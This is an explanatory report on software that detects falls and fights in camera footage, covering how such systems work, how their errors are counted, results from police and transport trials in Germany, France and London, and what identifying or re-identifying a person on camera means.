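# Detecting falls and fights on camera without identifying people

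## How a camera system detects a fall or a fight

Behaviour recognition software labels what people in a video are doing, such as falling, hitting or kicking. Police forces, transport operators, hospitals and care homes use or test it because they have far more cameras than staff to watch them. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition*, a survey by Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues (2026), defines the output as an action label or a score for how unusual a scene is. Raw video, the camera picture before anyone applies any protection to it, shows much more than this, including faces, clothing, skin tone, build and gait. Someone can use these details to attempt identification, which means attaching a name or a known record to a person, or re-identification, which means recognising that two recordings show the same person, with or without a name. A fall alarm needs neither, and much of the dispute about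 these systems concerns whether operators can have the alarm without making either possible.

### Public and semi-public space

Public space means streets, squares and parks that anyone may enter without asking. Semi-public space is open to many people, but an operator sets the terms of entry. Examples include stations, shopping centres, hospital corridors and care home common rooms. These are working definitions, and legal definitions vary.

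The police usually run the cameras on public squares. Euro Security's *Police work of the future* (2023) describes the start of a test on Hamburg's Hansaplatz, where four cameras with behaviour recognition sent alerts to the local police station's guard room. Berlin's police plan to begin at Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction, according to *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73* (2026), the verbatim record of a hearing in the city's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, on 1 June 2026.

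Rail operators normally run the cameras in stations. Indian Railways has cameras at 3,215 stations and in 13,409 coaches, Pathak reported in *Indian Railways Installs CCTV At 3,215 Stations, 13,409 Coaches*. New York's transit agency wants to spend $5 million to $10 million testing train-mounted cameras that would detect people on the tracks and track erratic movement at the platform edge, Khalifeh wrote in *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people* (2026). A smaller British project aims to use existing cameras at isolated and unstaffed stations to alert remote operators, the University of Huddersfield announced in *Uni develops AI-vision system to make railway stations safer and more accessible* (2026).

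Rail operators have good reason to want to detect falls. In London, slips, trips and falls account for an average of 77 per cent of the most serious customer incidents, according to the *Rail customer safety update* (2025) from TfL, the city's transport authority. Falls are also a problem in care homes, but homes can ask residents for consent when they move in, while rail passengers are not asked before they travel. For *Impact forces in backward falls*, two homes in British Columbia gave researchers footage of residents' falls, and each resident or a proxy had consented on admission.

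### From the platform to the control room

Suppose a woman on a station platform trips over a bag and falls while a camera under the roof records her at 25 frames a second.

Those frames first go to a person detector, a neural network that marks where people are in the picture. *Unsupervised Keypoints for Real-Time Fall Detection* (Haque, Kosinski and colleagues, 2026) uses a common one, YOLOv8, to cut each human figure out of its background, so that furniture and changing light interfere less with the later steps. A tracker then links the figure in one frame to the matching figure in the next and gives it a temporary number. Without that link, the system would have separate postures but no record of movement. Tracking is harder in a crowd. If a man walks in front of the woman as she trips, the tracker may lose her or give her number to him.

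Engineers can then take one of two routes. One is to reduce the woman to a stick figure, using the positions of her joints in each frame, which a second neural network estimates from the picture. The system in *A new design of a fall detection system integrating landmark identification* (2026) locates 33 points on the body and turns them into 132 numbers per frame. Its developers trimmed their training clips to 50 frames, about a second and a half, so 6,600 numbers describe a whole fall. Some points will be missing because a bench hides a leg or the estimate is poor. Haque and colleagues fill short gaps by drawing a straight line between the last reliable position and the next one. They then shift and rescale the coordinates so that a fall far from the camera produces much the same numbers as one close to it.

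The reliability of the stick figure depends on the quality of the video. *Computationally efficient non-Intrusive pre-impact fall detection system* (2025), which describes software meant to recognise a fall before the body reaches the ground, reports that joint estimation is nearly 100 per cent accurate on good video. Golda, Thiemich and colleagues worked with surveillance footage in *For the Sake of Privacy* and concluded that getting good stick figures still needs special attention. These findings are compatible, because a roof camera on a crowded platform seldom delivers good video.

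The other approach uses features instead of joints. Features are the numbers a neural network computes from a video and uses to make its decision. *Vi-SAFE* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) detects fights this way with two networks. The first extracts the regions of the picture that contain people, and the second labels the clip violent or not. On RWF-2000, a collection of real-world clips that show either fighting or ordinary activity, the second network labelled 77 per cent of clips correctly on its own and 88 per cent when the first network found the people beforehand.

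Either way, the numbers go to a classifier, which computes a score for "fall" or "fight", and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Many designs also wait to see whether the condition lasts. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor*, a wait of a fifth of a second produced about a hundred false alerts for every hour in which nobody was lying down. A longer wait would have removed many of them but delayed the alarm.

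An officer checks each alert before a patrol is sent. Markus Müller leads the Mannheim and Hamburg projects, which use software from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. He told Berlin's state parliament that his system opens a window on an officer's screen and shows which camera to check. The officer looks, then either dismisses the alert or sends a patrol, which Müller said can arrive within one or two minutes. That is too late to stop the first punch, but Müller hopes to prevent the escalation after it, when someone is on the ground and others are kicking his head.

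Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, doubted at the same hearing that the officer is much of a safeguard, since people tend to trust a machine's output (automation bias). Müller replied that Mannheim's officers would not tolerate constantly being sent to places where nothing was happening. Philipp Knopp, who studied the Hamburg test at Chemnitz University of Technology, suggested that staff are more critical of a first-generation system they know to be faulty than they may be of a later one. None of the three gave figures on how often officers overrule the software.

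### What a fall and a fight look like

A fall has two visible parts, a fast descent and a body that stays down. *Vision–Floor Sensor Fusion for Non-Wearable Indoor Fall Detection* combines thresholds for the speed of descent and the force on floor sensors with a minimum time lying down. In 80 trials, eight volunteers walked, sat, bent, knelt and lay down on purpose. Two trials set off a false alarm, both because a volunteer lay down by dropping quickly to the floor, a movement much like a fall.

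Real falls are less uniform than acted ones. *Fall incidents unraveled* describes 26 falls recorded by cameras in the homes of three frail older people. In the 21 falls that could be timed, the critical phase lasted 1.1 to 3.8 seconds, with an average of 1.9. The other five happened in two parts, for instance because the person grabbed something on the way down. Nine of the 26 began while someone was getting on or off a bed, sofa or wheelchair, which leaves a shorter drop than a fall from standing. *The Effect of Fall Biomechanics on Risk for Hip Fracture* notes that care-home residents also often turn as they fall, so they land facing a different way from the one in which they lost their balance. A strict speed threshold would miss some of these falls, while a loose one would include people who sit down heavily. Falls by three frail people are also a poor guide to other falls, such as a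 commuter tripping over a bag. On an escalator, where many of London's serious falls happen, a system can't rely on the person lying still, because the steps carry them along.

The signs of a fight are contact between two bodies and fast limb movement. Müller argues that a punch requires a characteristic arm movement, and that kicking and choking have their own. The signs are weaker in milder violence. Aparicio Borjas, Elías Nieto and colleagues (2026), in *Human Activity Recognition Method for Moderate Violence Detection*, try to detect pushing from how far a body leans and from the angles between shoulders and hips.

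Harmless behaviour can involve the same movements as a fall or a fight. Hamburg officers told Knopp that the software had flagged hugs as possible choking, and that it had also flagged children kicking footballs, people with prams, and people lying on the ground, who on Hansaplatz are often homeless. A hug and a stranglehold both put one person's arms around another's upper body. They differ in pressure and consent, which joint positions don't record. A camera also flattens depth, so two people standing one behind the other can appear to touch. Marx's general objection is that there is no sensor for aggression or criminal intent. Many punches are still recognisable, but some errors come from the scene itself, and better joint estimates will not remove them.

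### How to count the errors

Imagine that the platform camera records 10,000 short scenes in a month, and that ten of them contain a real fall.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless scenes | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

Recall is the share of real incidents that raise an alarm, here 90 per cent (9 of 10). The false positive rate is the share of harmless scenes that raise an alarm, here 1 per cent (100 of 9,990). Precision is the share of alarms that are real incidents, here about 8 per cent (9 of 109). A brochure could quote the first two figures for the month, but an officer answering that month's alarms would find most of them false. Plain accuracy, the share of all scenes labelled correctly, is misleading here because a system that never raised an alarm would score 99.9 per cent.

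Precision is low because falls are rare. On a test set of 1,000 falls and 1,000 harmless clips, the same detector would give 900 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 99 per cent. So the precision of 0.72 that Aparicio Borjas and colleagues report for steeply angled street cameras holds only for the mix of pushing and ordinary behaviour in their recordings. Marx applied the same reasoning to Berlin. He assumed at least 100,000 scenes a day on a busy square, guessed that 100 to 1,000 of them would be real incidents, and took from press reports the goal that three in four alarms be genuine. To meet that goal, even if the software caught every incident, it could raise a false alarm in only about one in 3,000 harmless scenes with 100 incidents a day, or one in 300 with 1,000.

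All of these figures depend on where the operator sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more falls but also flags more harmless movements, such as someone bending to tie a shoe. Plotting recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen incident gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless scene. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it does not account for how rare incidents are, so a system with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms.

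### Named acts and departures from the usual

Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples of particular acts, or they can train a model on ordinary footage and have it flag whatever differs from it. The second approach, called anomaly detection, does not require developers to collect recordings of rare violence or foresee every kind of incident. A typical version learns to reconstruct normal movement, and the worse its reconstruction of a new scene, the higher the anomaly score.

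Müller places his system in the first group. He told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that his team trains it on real examples of kicking, hitting and choking, and that he doubts anyone could define an "atypical" movement. He acknowledged that the system would not react to a man walking through a pedestrian zone with a rifle at the ready, because nobody has trained the network on that posture. He wants to add it next. But according to Euro Security, Hamburg's police said at the launch in 2023 that the software evaluates stick figures for "possible atypical movement patterns", such as hitting, kicking, pushing and the gathering of onlookers. Müller is the better authority on how his team trains the network, though the list of acts may also have changed in the three years since. The difference matters to people on the square because a list of acts can be published and debated, while what counts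 as "unusual" depends on the training footage.

There is also a technical reason to specify which acts a system should detect. Anomaly detectors learn only what is normal, not what distinguishes a fall, so Haque and colleagues expect them to struggle when ordinary postures resemble a falling body. Golda and colleagues, some of them at the Fraunhofer institute that developed the Hamburg software, trained a model on stick figures with and without examples of abnormal behaviour. On a public collection of videos of fallen people, the model reached an AUC of 0.62 when trained on normal behaviour alone and 0.93 with abnormal examples included. On their own real-world recordings of fights and aggression, adding abnormal examples raised the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.72.

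### Models that describe the scene in words

By 2024 researchers had also begun trying vision-language models, general-purpose systems that produce text from pictures or video. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, had such a model write a short description of each clip. A separate language model then scored how strongly the description implied each label on a list, and the system chose the label with the highest score. Neither model was trained for the task. To look for a new kind of incident, an operator would add a label to the list, whereas a system like Müller's needs new recordings and new training.

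On the RWF-2000 fight clips, the four models tested reached 82 to 86 per cent accuracy, close to Chang and colleagues' purpose-built system. Their false positive rates ran from 8.5 to 24.5 per cent, too high for any control room. The models were small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and larger ones may well do better. But the scoring was generous, since a long video counted as correct if the model ranked the right label first in any one of its segments.

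The wording of the prompt affects the results. One prompt in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* (2026) asks for a 1 if the video shows "any deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior" and a 0 otherwise, which has the same vagueness as anomaly detection. *Unlocking Vision-Language Models for Video Anomaly Detection via Fine-Grained Prompting* (2025) reports better results from naming specific acts such as punching. When asked a general question, the models tend to interpret scenes as harmless and often miss crimes. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) attributes this partly to training material in which ordinary scenes far outnumber violent ones.

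Such models need a lot of computing power, so some designs run a smaller filter first. In *Federated Binary Gating with Server-Side Vision-Language Inference for Surveillance Anomaly Classification* (2026), a small model near the camera sorts clips into normal and suspicious, and only the suspicious ones go to a central server, where the larger model labels them. The alarm about the woman on the platform would then be more informative and might mention the bag, but the clip sent out of the station would show the woman herself as well as her fall.

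## How well falls and fights are detected in real places

The case for accepting behaviour recognition depends on what it catches. Accuracy on a test dataset is a weak guide to what it will catch in real places, because researchers seldom have recordings of real falls and fights to test on. Several police forces and transport operators have tried such software in public, but few counted its errors carefully, and hardly any counted the incidents it missed.

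### Staged falls and borrowed fights

Researchers rarely capture real falls on camera, and they can't ask frail older people to fall for a data set. Most collections therefore show healthy volunteers falling on purpose, usually onto a mat in a well-lit room with nobody else in the way. The harmless movements are often acted too, as in the floor-sensor experiment described earlier. These volunteers move differently from a care home resident who slides off the bed while reaching for a walking frame, or a commuter who grabs at a stranger's sleeve while falling.

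Video datasets of fights often draw on films, televised sport or the web. In films, the crew lights the fight and points the camera at it. Ice hockey players fight in uniform on a white surface, so a network can score well by learning what a hockey fight looks like and still fail in a station underpass. Web datasets such as RWF-2000 are closer to the real task because the violence is real. But people tend to upload clips in which the fight is visible, and fighting makes up a far larger share of these datasets than of a day's footage from a public square.

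Even when trained on abnormal examples, the model from Golda and colleagues did much worse on the team's own recordings of real fights than on public videos of fallen people. The comparison gives a rough idea of the gap between staged and real footage, but staging can't explain the whole difference because the acts differ too.

Care homes and hospitals are better placed to collect real footage because they can obtain consent and keep the same camera in the same room for years. The British Columbia footage of falls was collected this way. Researchers have also used recordings from a dementia unit to compare stick figures with silhouettes, as discussed below under stick figures. But a system that works well in one building may not work well in another.

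Police projects have run into the same shortage. Mayr, Bückner and colleagues (2023), in *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss*, asked the government of Baden-Württemberg how the Mannheim project was going. The state's interior ministry replied that public training data was generally unavailable, so in 2020 the project had filmed 136 scripted scenes of situations relevant to police. Preparing and labelling them delayed the work. The software also learned from real alarms that officers had confirmed. Müller told Berlin's parliament in 2026 that his team trains on real examples of assaults, but he did not say how many or how much of the training still relied on acted scenes.

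Demonstrations for politicians have the same weakness. Burkard Dregger, a Christian Democrat in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, described one he had seen on Stuttgart's Schlossplatz, in which a man drew a machete and ran through the crowd. Guided by the software, officers already on the square disarmed him within 60 seconds. Marx replied that this was a staged scene with a clear action. He said that on an ordinary day in Berlin, people block one another from the camera's view, and there is backlight, shadow and rain.

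The official evaluation of a French trial, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), supports Marx on several of these points. Results in real places generally differed from those in the laboratory. Operators had set up the software in fine weather before the 2024 Olympics, and they had to switch some cameras off temporarily when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games. Detection was clearly worse at night, even with infrared. It was better in metro and station corridors than in open spaces, and cameras closer to people produced fewer false alarms. Detection should therefore work better in a hospital corridor than in a city square, although the trial did not include a hospital.

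### Mannheim: alarms without a log

Germany's longest-running project, in Mannheim, began in December 2018 and was planned to last five years. By December 2023 the system was generating alarms, but the project used them only to develop the software further. Officers still found incidents by watching the screens, as with ordinary cameras.

Mayr and colleagues asked how many relevant incidents the software had recognised each month. The ministry couldn't tell them because the project did not log the alarms in a standard form. In the same reply, the ministry called the system's results very reliable and robust but conceded that the software was not ready for the market. Without a standard log, nobody outside the project can check whether the results are reliable.

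Müller blames the pandemic for the slow progress. He told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin that it took up three of the five years, and that during lockdowns his team could not enter police headquarters to install updates. The ministry extended the project to November 2026 and announced an evaluation involving scientists for early 2027.

The ministry did have figures for what officers spotted on the screens themselves, which give an idea of how many incidents there are to detect. From January to October 2023, officers spotted 552 incidents relevant to the police across the city, fewer than two a day. A patrol intervened at once in 334 of them. Of those 334, the police suspected a criminal offence in 185 and a minor infringement in 22. The other 127 involved such things as drunk or helpless people and medical emergencies. Patrols arrived within a few minutes on average.

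These results come from people watching ordinary video, so they are the standard any software has to beat. They also show a gap in what the Mannheim software detects. A system trained only on kicking, hitting and choking would not react to someone who simply collapses, but an officer watching a screen might.

### Hamburg's Hansaplatz

The narrower purpose of the Hamburg test was to find out whether models trained in Mannheim would work elsewhere. After three months of planning, the software ran on four existing cameras for three months in 2023. The plan did not include extra training on local footage.

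Two witnesses gave Berlin's parliament different counts of the alarms. Knopp reported one suspected offence, eleven incidents relevant to the police and more than 1,000 alarms with no relevance to criminal law. Marx reported 1,400 alerts, eleven of them relevant to the police. The two accounts are compatible if Knopp's "more than 1,000" is a loose figure for the remaining alerts.

The number eleven comes from Hamburg's own evaluation. A German Press Agency report, republished in Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*, gives the number and includes comments on the test from a spokesperson for the city's interior ministry. According to the report, one of the eleven cases was a dangerous assault, so Knopp's suspected offence is probably one of the eleven.

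Based on Marx's total, precision was 0.8 per cent. The software raised about 15 alerts a day, roughly four per camera, and about one alert every eight days mattered to the police.

Hamburg's police collected these figures but, according to Knopp, do not consider them very valid. One reason may be how officers sorted the alerts. They marked each one as relevant to the police, completely irrelevant or "technically relevant", and Knopp said that a proper test would need to define these categories. An alert is presumably technically relevant when the software correctly recognises a movement but nothing is wrong, as when a child kicks a football. By these figures, about 99 alerts in 100 gave the police nothing to do, but the software may have recognised the movement correctly in some of them.

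The number of assaults the software missed is unknown. Neither witness had a figure, and Marx wants pilot projects to publish how many incidents the software missed, how many scenes it observed and how many alarms it should have raised. Knopp's team could not provide a figure either, because the police did not let the researchers spend time with the staff who watch the screens, so the team relied on interviews with senior officers.

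Even so, the interior ministry's spokesperson told the agency that the added value, meaning early detection and rapid intervention, "can be considered a given". But Hamburg changed its staffing along with its software. Knopp said officers used to watch the Hansaplatz footage alongside their paperwork, whereas the city now has a control room dedicated to monitoring. The staffing change alone could explain faster intervention, and without a comparison period, the test can't separate its effect from the software's.

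Hamburg has since extended the system to Hachmannplatz, next to the main station. *AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg*, a November 2025 entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, reports that the system identified a dangerous assault and that the police were able to intervene in time. The entry is a short machine-generated summary that gives neither the date of the assault nor the number of other alerts. The 2023 test also turned up one dangerous assault, which may be the same one. Either way, the software has caught at least one serious attack on a real square, but one detection isn't enough to estimate how often it would catch others.

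### What rare incidents demand of the software

Four alerts per camera per day is not many. Precision on Hansaplatz was low mainly because there were so few incidents to detect, and the same applies to any public square.

Marx's calculation for Berlin, as given earlier, assumed that the software would catch every incident. A more realistic assumption is that it misses one in ten, a recall of 90 per cent, though none of the public trials measured recall for falls or fights. Suppose the cameras on a square record 100,000 scenes a day, of which 100 are real incidents. The software then raises 90 true alarms. If at most one alarm in four may be false, it can raise no more than 30 false ones. There are 99,900 harmless scenes, so the false positive rate can be no higher than 30 divided by 99,900, or about 0.03 per cent.

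In general, the highest permissible false positive rate is

recall × incidents × (1 − precision) ÷ (precision × harmless scenes).

With 1,000 incidents a day, the software would raise 900 true alarms and could add 300 false ones, which allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 per cent. Marx guessed that there would be 100 to 1,000 incidents a day, but the experience of other cities suggests this is far too high. Officers in Mannheim found fewer than two relevant matters a day across the whole city, so the last row of the table shows a square with two incidents a day.

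| Real incidents a day | True alarms | False alarms allowed | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 30 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.0006% |

With two incidents a day, the software could make only one mistake in roughly 167,000 harmless scenes. At the lowest false positive rate that Benschop and colleagues measured for their vision-language models, this square would have about 8,500 false alarms a day. The Hamburg software raised far fewer, nearly 1,400 in three months, but its eleven relevant alerts would have left room for only three or four false ones in that time.

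The calculation has weaknesses. A "scene" has no fixed length, and someone who walks past four cameras may be counted four times. Mistakes also come in clusters. People in Hamburg told Knopp's team that sitting with dangling legs seemed to set off the alarm, and a person who does that for half an hour could trigger it repeatedly. Operators can suppress repeats. RATP, which runs much of the Paris transport network, had its supplier set a minimum gap between alerts of the same type from the same camera and zone. It chose only 30 seconds because it might have missed a new event with a longer gap.

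Not every operator needs three in four alarms to be genuine. A hospital might reasonably accept nine false alarms for each patient it finds on the floor, if a nurse is nearby and a look at the screen is enough, but a police force that sends a patrol to every alarm could not. The acceptable rate depends on how much work a false alarm creates and on what happens to a person whose fall or beating goes unnoticed.

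### A person on the ground in France

France ran a much larger trial, although it did not look for fights. A May 2023 law allowed the police and transport operators to analyse camera footage in real time at large events, to detect a limited list of dangers. Between April and December 2024 they used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and with about 800 cameras. The Paris police, RATP and the national railway, SNCF, used software from Wintics, while the city of Cannes used a product from Videtics.

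The list of events to detect included "a person on the ground following a fall", but only the Paris police and Cannes tried to detect this one. The Comité d'évaluation judged the performance very unsatisfactory. In Paris the software confused people with any object of similar size on the street, and it produced so many false alarms during set-up that the police dropped this function before live operation began. In Cannes it classified the pavement as a person on the ground. The committee thought the underlying difficulty was telling people who have fallen from people who have chosen to lie down. Wintics acknowledged the weakness and said everyone had known of it since the contract was signed. The interior ministry still considered the test worthwhile.

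The committee gave no precision or recall for falls, so its results can't be compared with the laboratory figures, but its examples show where errors arise. Mistaking pavement for a body is an error in the person detector, the first stage of the process, and better posture analysis later can't correct it. Telling a fallen person from a resting one is a separate problem. Software could use the speed of the descent, but only if a camera captured it, and on a crowded street it often won't.

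SNCF and RATP left out falls. SNCF limited itself to four kinds of event that it said met a real operational need: people in forbidden areas, sudden crowd movements, overcrowding and abandoned objects. Leaving out falls is surprising because many of London's serious incidents are falls. One possible reason is that passengers usually report a fall themselves, whereas nobody may notice a trespasser in a tunnel.

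Results on these simpler tasks show how a fairly good detector performs in a station. During the Olympics, RATP counted 1,222 correct alarms and 324 false ones for people in forbidden areas, a precision of 79 per cent. For abandoned objects, it counted 42 correct and 151 false, or 22 per cent. Of the 1,569 correct alarms of all types, staff passed only 14 on to the security control room. Most of the rest were accurate but of no use, such as an alarm about a maintenance worker who was supposed to be on the tracks. The committee therefore separated technical false alarms, in which the software misidentifies what is happening, from operational ones, in which it is correct but nobody needs to act. A fall detector would produce many operational false alarms wherever people sit or lie on the floor.

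The French evaluators also struggled to count missed events. This requires people to watch the same video and note what the software missed, which the operators seldom did. The committee asked several times for at least a sample of these checks. SNCF searched its control room's incident sheets but found no case that matched the cameras and events in the trial. The committee would also have liked staff to act out incidents in front of the live cameras, for instance by leaving a bag or entering a closed area. This would at least have given an estimate of recall at each site, although acted scenes are a poor substitute for real ones in training.

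Without such checks, a low number of false alarms can be misleading. Some operators had set their thresholds high to avoid disturbing staff. RATP set a very high speed threshold for crowd movements, and the software reported none during the Olympics. There may have been none, or the software may have missed them.

Few alarms led to an intervention. The Paris police credited the software with one intervention, and SNCF credited it with seven over the whole trial. RATP staff passed on 62 cases for a further check, some of which led to an intervention. In Cannes, the only alarm that sent officers out was for a blunt katana that someone had won at a funfair. The committee attributed the low numbers partly to the exceptional number of police at the Olympics, who could see most incidents for themselves. The software was more useful on an uninhabited island near the rowing venue, which had no patrols,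 so it may also be more useful at a lonely station at night than at the Stade de France.

The French Senate concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several arguments for a longer trial. A rapporteur in the National Assembly has since examined how such a trial might work at the 2030 Winter Games.

### Stations in London and Hamburg

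Transport for London ran a range of detection models on the existing cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. The system notified staff about customers' movements and behaviour. Transport for London had begun exploring the idea in 2021 with the telecoms company Virgin Media O2. According to Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*, which draws on reporting by WIRED magazine, the trial lasted from October 2022 to September 2023 and used 11 algorithms. They issued more than 44,000 alerts, of which 19,000 went to station staff in real time.

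That is about 120 alerts a day from one station, or eight times as many as Hansaplatz produced. But the total includes alerts for things like fare dodging and weapons, so it doesn't measure how well the system found falls or fights. It does show how quickly alerts add up when an operator looks for many kinds of behaviour. A later London trial was much narrower. *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* describes software at Custom House station that looks for people and objects on the rails, ignores the trains, and alerts the control centre. Like the forbidden areas in France, a railway track has a clear boundary, so software can detect that someone has crossed it without interpreting what they are doing.

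When the Hansaplatz test began, Hamburg's interior senator, Andy Grote, saw potential for the technology in trains and stations, Euro Security reported. The city's underground operator, Hamburger Hochbahn, started its own pilot in 2025, which covered three busy stations, Barmbek, Baumwall and Berliner Tor, at different times, according to its press release *Erhöhte Sicherheit am Bahnsteig* (2 July 2026). The software looks for people on the tracks, people lying down, crowding on the platform and fights, and the control room checks every alert. Of all the trials, this is the closest to the case of the woman who trips over a bag.

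Hochbahn called the tests promising but published no count of correct or false alerts. It reported that new cameras had considerable advantages over those already in its stations, which matters for cost because projects such as the British one for unstaffed stations are intended to use existing cameras. The company also said the software needs more training before it can help reliably. Hochbahn is continuing the tests at Barmbek and Baumwall and plans to add Landungsbrücken in 2026 and the southern part of the main station in 2027. It now wants to work out how the control room should handle the alerts.

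### Dismissing false alarms and training them away

Müller thinks his system's false alarms do little harm. He compared the system to a colleague on patrol who taps an officer on the shoulder and points at something, and to callers to the emergency number, who also make tens of thousands of false reports. He gave no figure for how long an officer needs to dismiss a false alarm, but a glance at a screen may take only seconds. At Hansaplatz's rate of 15 alerts a day, even a full minute for each would take a quarter of an hour. Even with a precision of 0.8 per cent, the system may be worthwhile for the police if those checks save one person from being kicked in the head.

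This argument is strong for four cameras, but it weakens as the number of alerts grows. SNCF has about 20,000 cameras in its stations and only a few dozen people to watch them. At Hamburg's rate, those cameras would produce about 76,000 alerts a day. During the 2024 Cannes film festival, software running on no more than 17 cameras raised 37,194 alarms. Operators processed 25,639 of them, and none of those required anyone to go to the scene. Nearly a third of the alarms went unprocessed, so a real emergency among them would have been detected but received no response.

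Checking an alert can also take more than a glance. The French software showed staff which camera to look at and what type of event to expect, but it did not mark where in the picture the event was, so on a full platform an operator might have to search for the person concerned. RATP would have liked a marker, while SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without being steered by the software. A marker saves time but may add to the automation bias that Marx warned about. Knopp could not observe the workload in Hamburg, but in other control rooms he has found that error-prone technology tends to increase it.

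The developers also answer that the software will improve with training. Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry reported clear progress in Mannheim, and Hamburg has since moved to allow training on footage from the square, which means keeping video for longer. Later systems could do better than the 2023 results, which came from a model that had not trained on local footage, and computer vision has advanced since then. When Dregger asked Marx whether he expected technical progress, Marx replied that neither of them could see into the future, but that the products on trial did not yet deliver what the police hoped for.

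False alarms can be reduced without retraining the software, as happened in Cannes. French law did not allow it to learn from the trial's footage, but by the 2024 Christmas market staff had far fewer false alarms to deal with. They had chosen fixed cameras that were not mounted too high, worked more closely with the supplier, spent more time on the settings and raised the threshold for an alarm. The higher threshold may have led to more missed incidents, but Cannes did not report the number missed. Many alerts were still wrong, although staff said the errors now made more sense to them.

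The developers of Hamburg's system would have to cut its false alarms by a factor of nearly 400, without missing more incidents, for three in four alarms to be genuine. Better training may achieve part of that, but harmless movements that look like an attack will still be hard to tell from a real one.

### The pilot at Kottbusser Tor

Berlin was still preparing its pilot when the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin held its hearing in June 2026. The police had awarded the contract for crime hot spots to the German company adesso, on condition that it use only European products. Besides Kottbusser Tor, the interior senator, Iris Spranger, named Warschauer Brücke, a bridge that hundreds of people cross at a time on their way to and from the trains.

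Vasili Franco of the Greens doubted that software could make out individual behaviour in such a "sea of people". But the police president, Barbara Slowik Meisel, expected unusual behaviour to stand out when everyone else is moving in the same direction. Müller said only that his system does not capture everything and that extra cameras could widen its view. The French results support Franco's doubt, because dense crowds hid people from the software even when it only had to detect someone standing in a forbidden area.

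Officers in Berlin will have to record, for every alert, why they did or did not send a patrol. These records should give a better count of useful and useless alarms than Hamburg had. They will not include assaults the software misses, unless the police also have people review a sample of the video or act out incidents in front of the cameras.

The police plan to evaluate the pilot themselves for now. Niklas Schrader of the Left party objected that they have a different interest in the outcome from independent researchers. Spranger left open whether the city would commission an outside report later. Slowik Meisel promised a rigorous evaluation and said the police would have to discuss whether the system was worth having if 99.9 per cent of its alerts were false. By Marx's count, 99.2 per cent of the alerts in Hamburg were false.

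## What it means to identify or re-identify someone on camera

A camera system that misses a fall in a crowd may still record enough to recognise the person who fell. People who argue about these systems often use "identify" to mean several different things, which need different amounts of data and affect the person on camera differently.

### Five kinds of recognition

If station staff compare a picture of the woman who tripped over a bag on the platform with photographs of banned passengers and find her name, they have identified her. Identification compares one picture with many, while verification compares one with one, for instance to check that the person at a staff door is the employee named on the badge. The person usually knows about this check because they have just presented the badge.

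Software re-identifies a person when it links two sightings of them, even if nobody ever learns who they are. For example, it might link a woman on the platform to a woman who came through the ticket hall ten minutes earlier.

Singling out means separating one person's data from everyone else's. The description "the woman who fell on platform 2 at 8.14" singles her out using one recording, whereas re-identification takes at least two recordings. Attribute inference means guessing something about a person, such as sex, age or health. For example, software might estimate that the woman is about seventy and has a limp. That could describe dozens of passengers, so it doesn't single her out, but a guess about someone's health can be sensitive in itself.

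Identifying someone in one recording can also identify them in others. Suppose the woman later pays by card at a kiosk, in view of a camera. Anyone who can match the payment to the picture then has her name, and can attach it to every earlier recording that re-identification has linked to that picture.

### Anonymous, pseudonymous and de-identified data

Data are anonymous if nobody can identify the people in them by means reasonably likely to be used. A monthly count of falls at a large station would normally qualify. Data are pseudonymous if a code replaces each person's name but still links that person's records, and someone can trace the code back to them. A care home that files its fall recordings under "resident 14" has pseudonymous data as long as a list matching numbers to residents exists. De-identified data have been changed to make identification harder, but the term doesn't specify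 how much harder. The legal definitions are stricter and vary between countries.

Researchers often blur these terms. In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) call their software for altering stick figures an "anonymizer" because the field does, but they state that they measure de-identification, a distinction vendors do not always make.

The temporary number that a tracker gives each person on camera is a pseudonym. If the system discards the number when a woman in a station leaves the picture, it links only a few seconds of her movement. If every camera she passes keeps the same number for her, it links her movements throughout her visit.

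### What a camera records about a person

Some identifying cues last for decades and others for an afternoon. They also differ in how far away a camera can pick them up and how widely someone can use them to link recordings.

| Cue | How long it lasts | How far it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Years, with slow ageing | Needs a fairly clear view, but can be matched with passport or police photographs |
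| Clothing | Usually a day | Visible from far away and from behind; links cameras on the same day |
| Body shape | Months or years | Visible from far away, though a loose coat hides much of it |
| Gait | Often years, but injury, shoes and heavy bags change it | Visible from far away and from behind; needs several steps |
| Companions | One trip, or years for a family | Wherever the same people appear together |
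| Place and time | A moment, or years for a routine | Narrows a search anywhere; can name someone if another record shows who was there |

The times in the table are rough. Clothing, for example, can make someone recognizable for much longer than a day. In MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025), Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, describes someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter and so looks the same on camera day after day.

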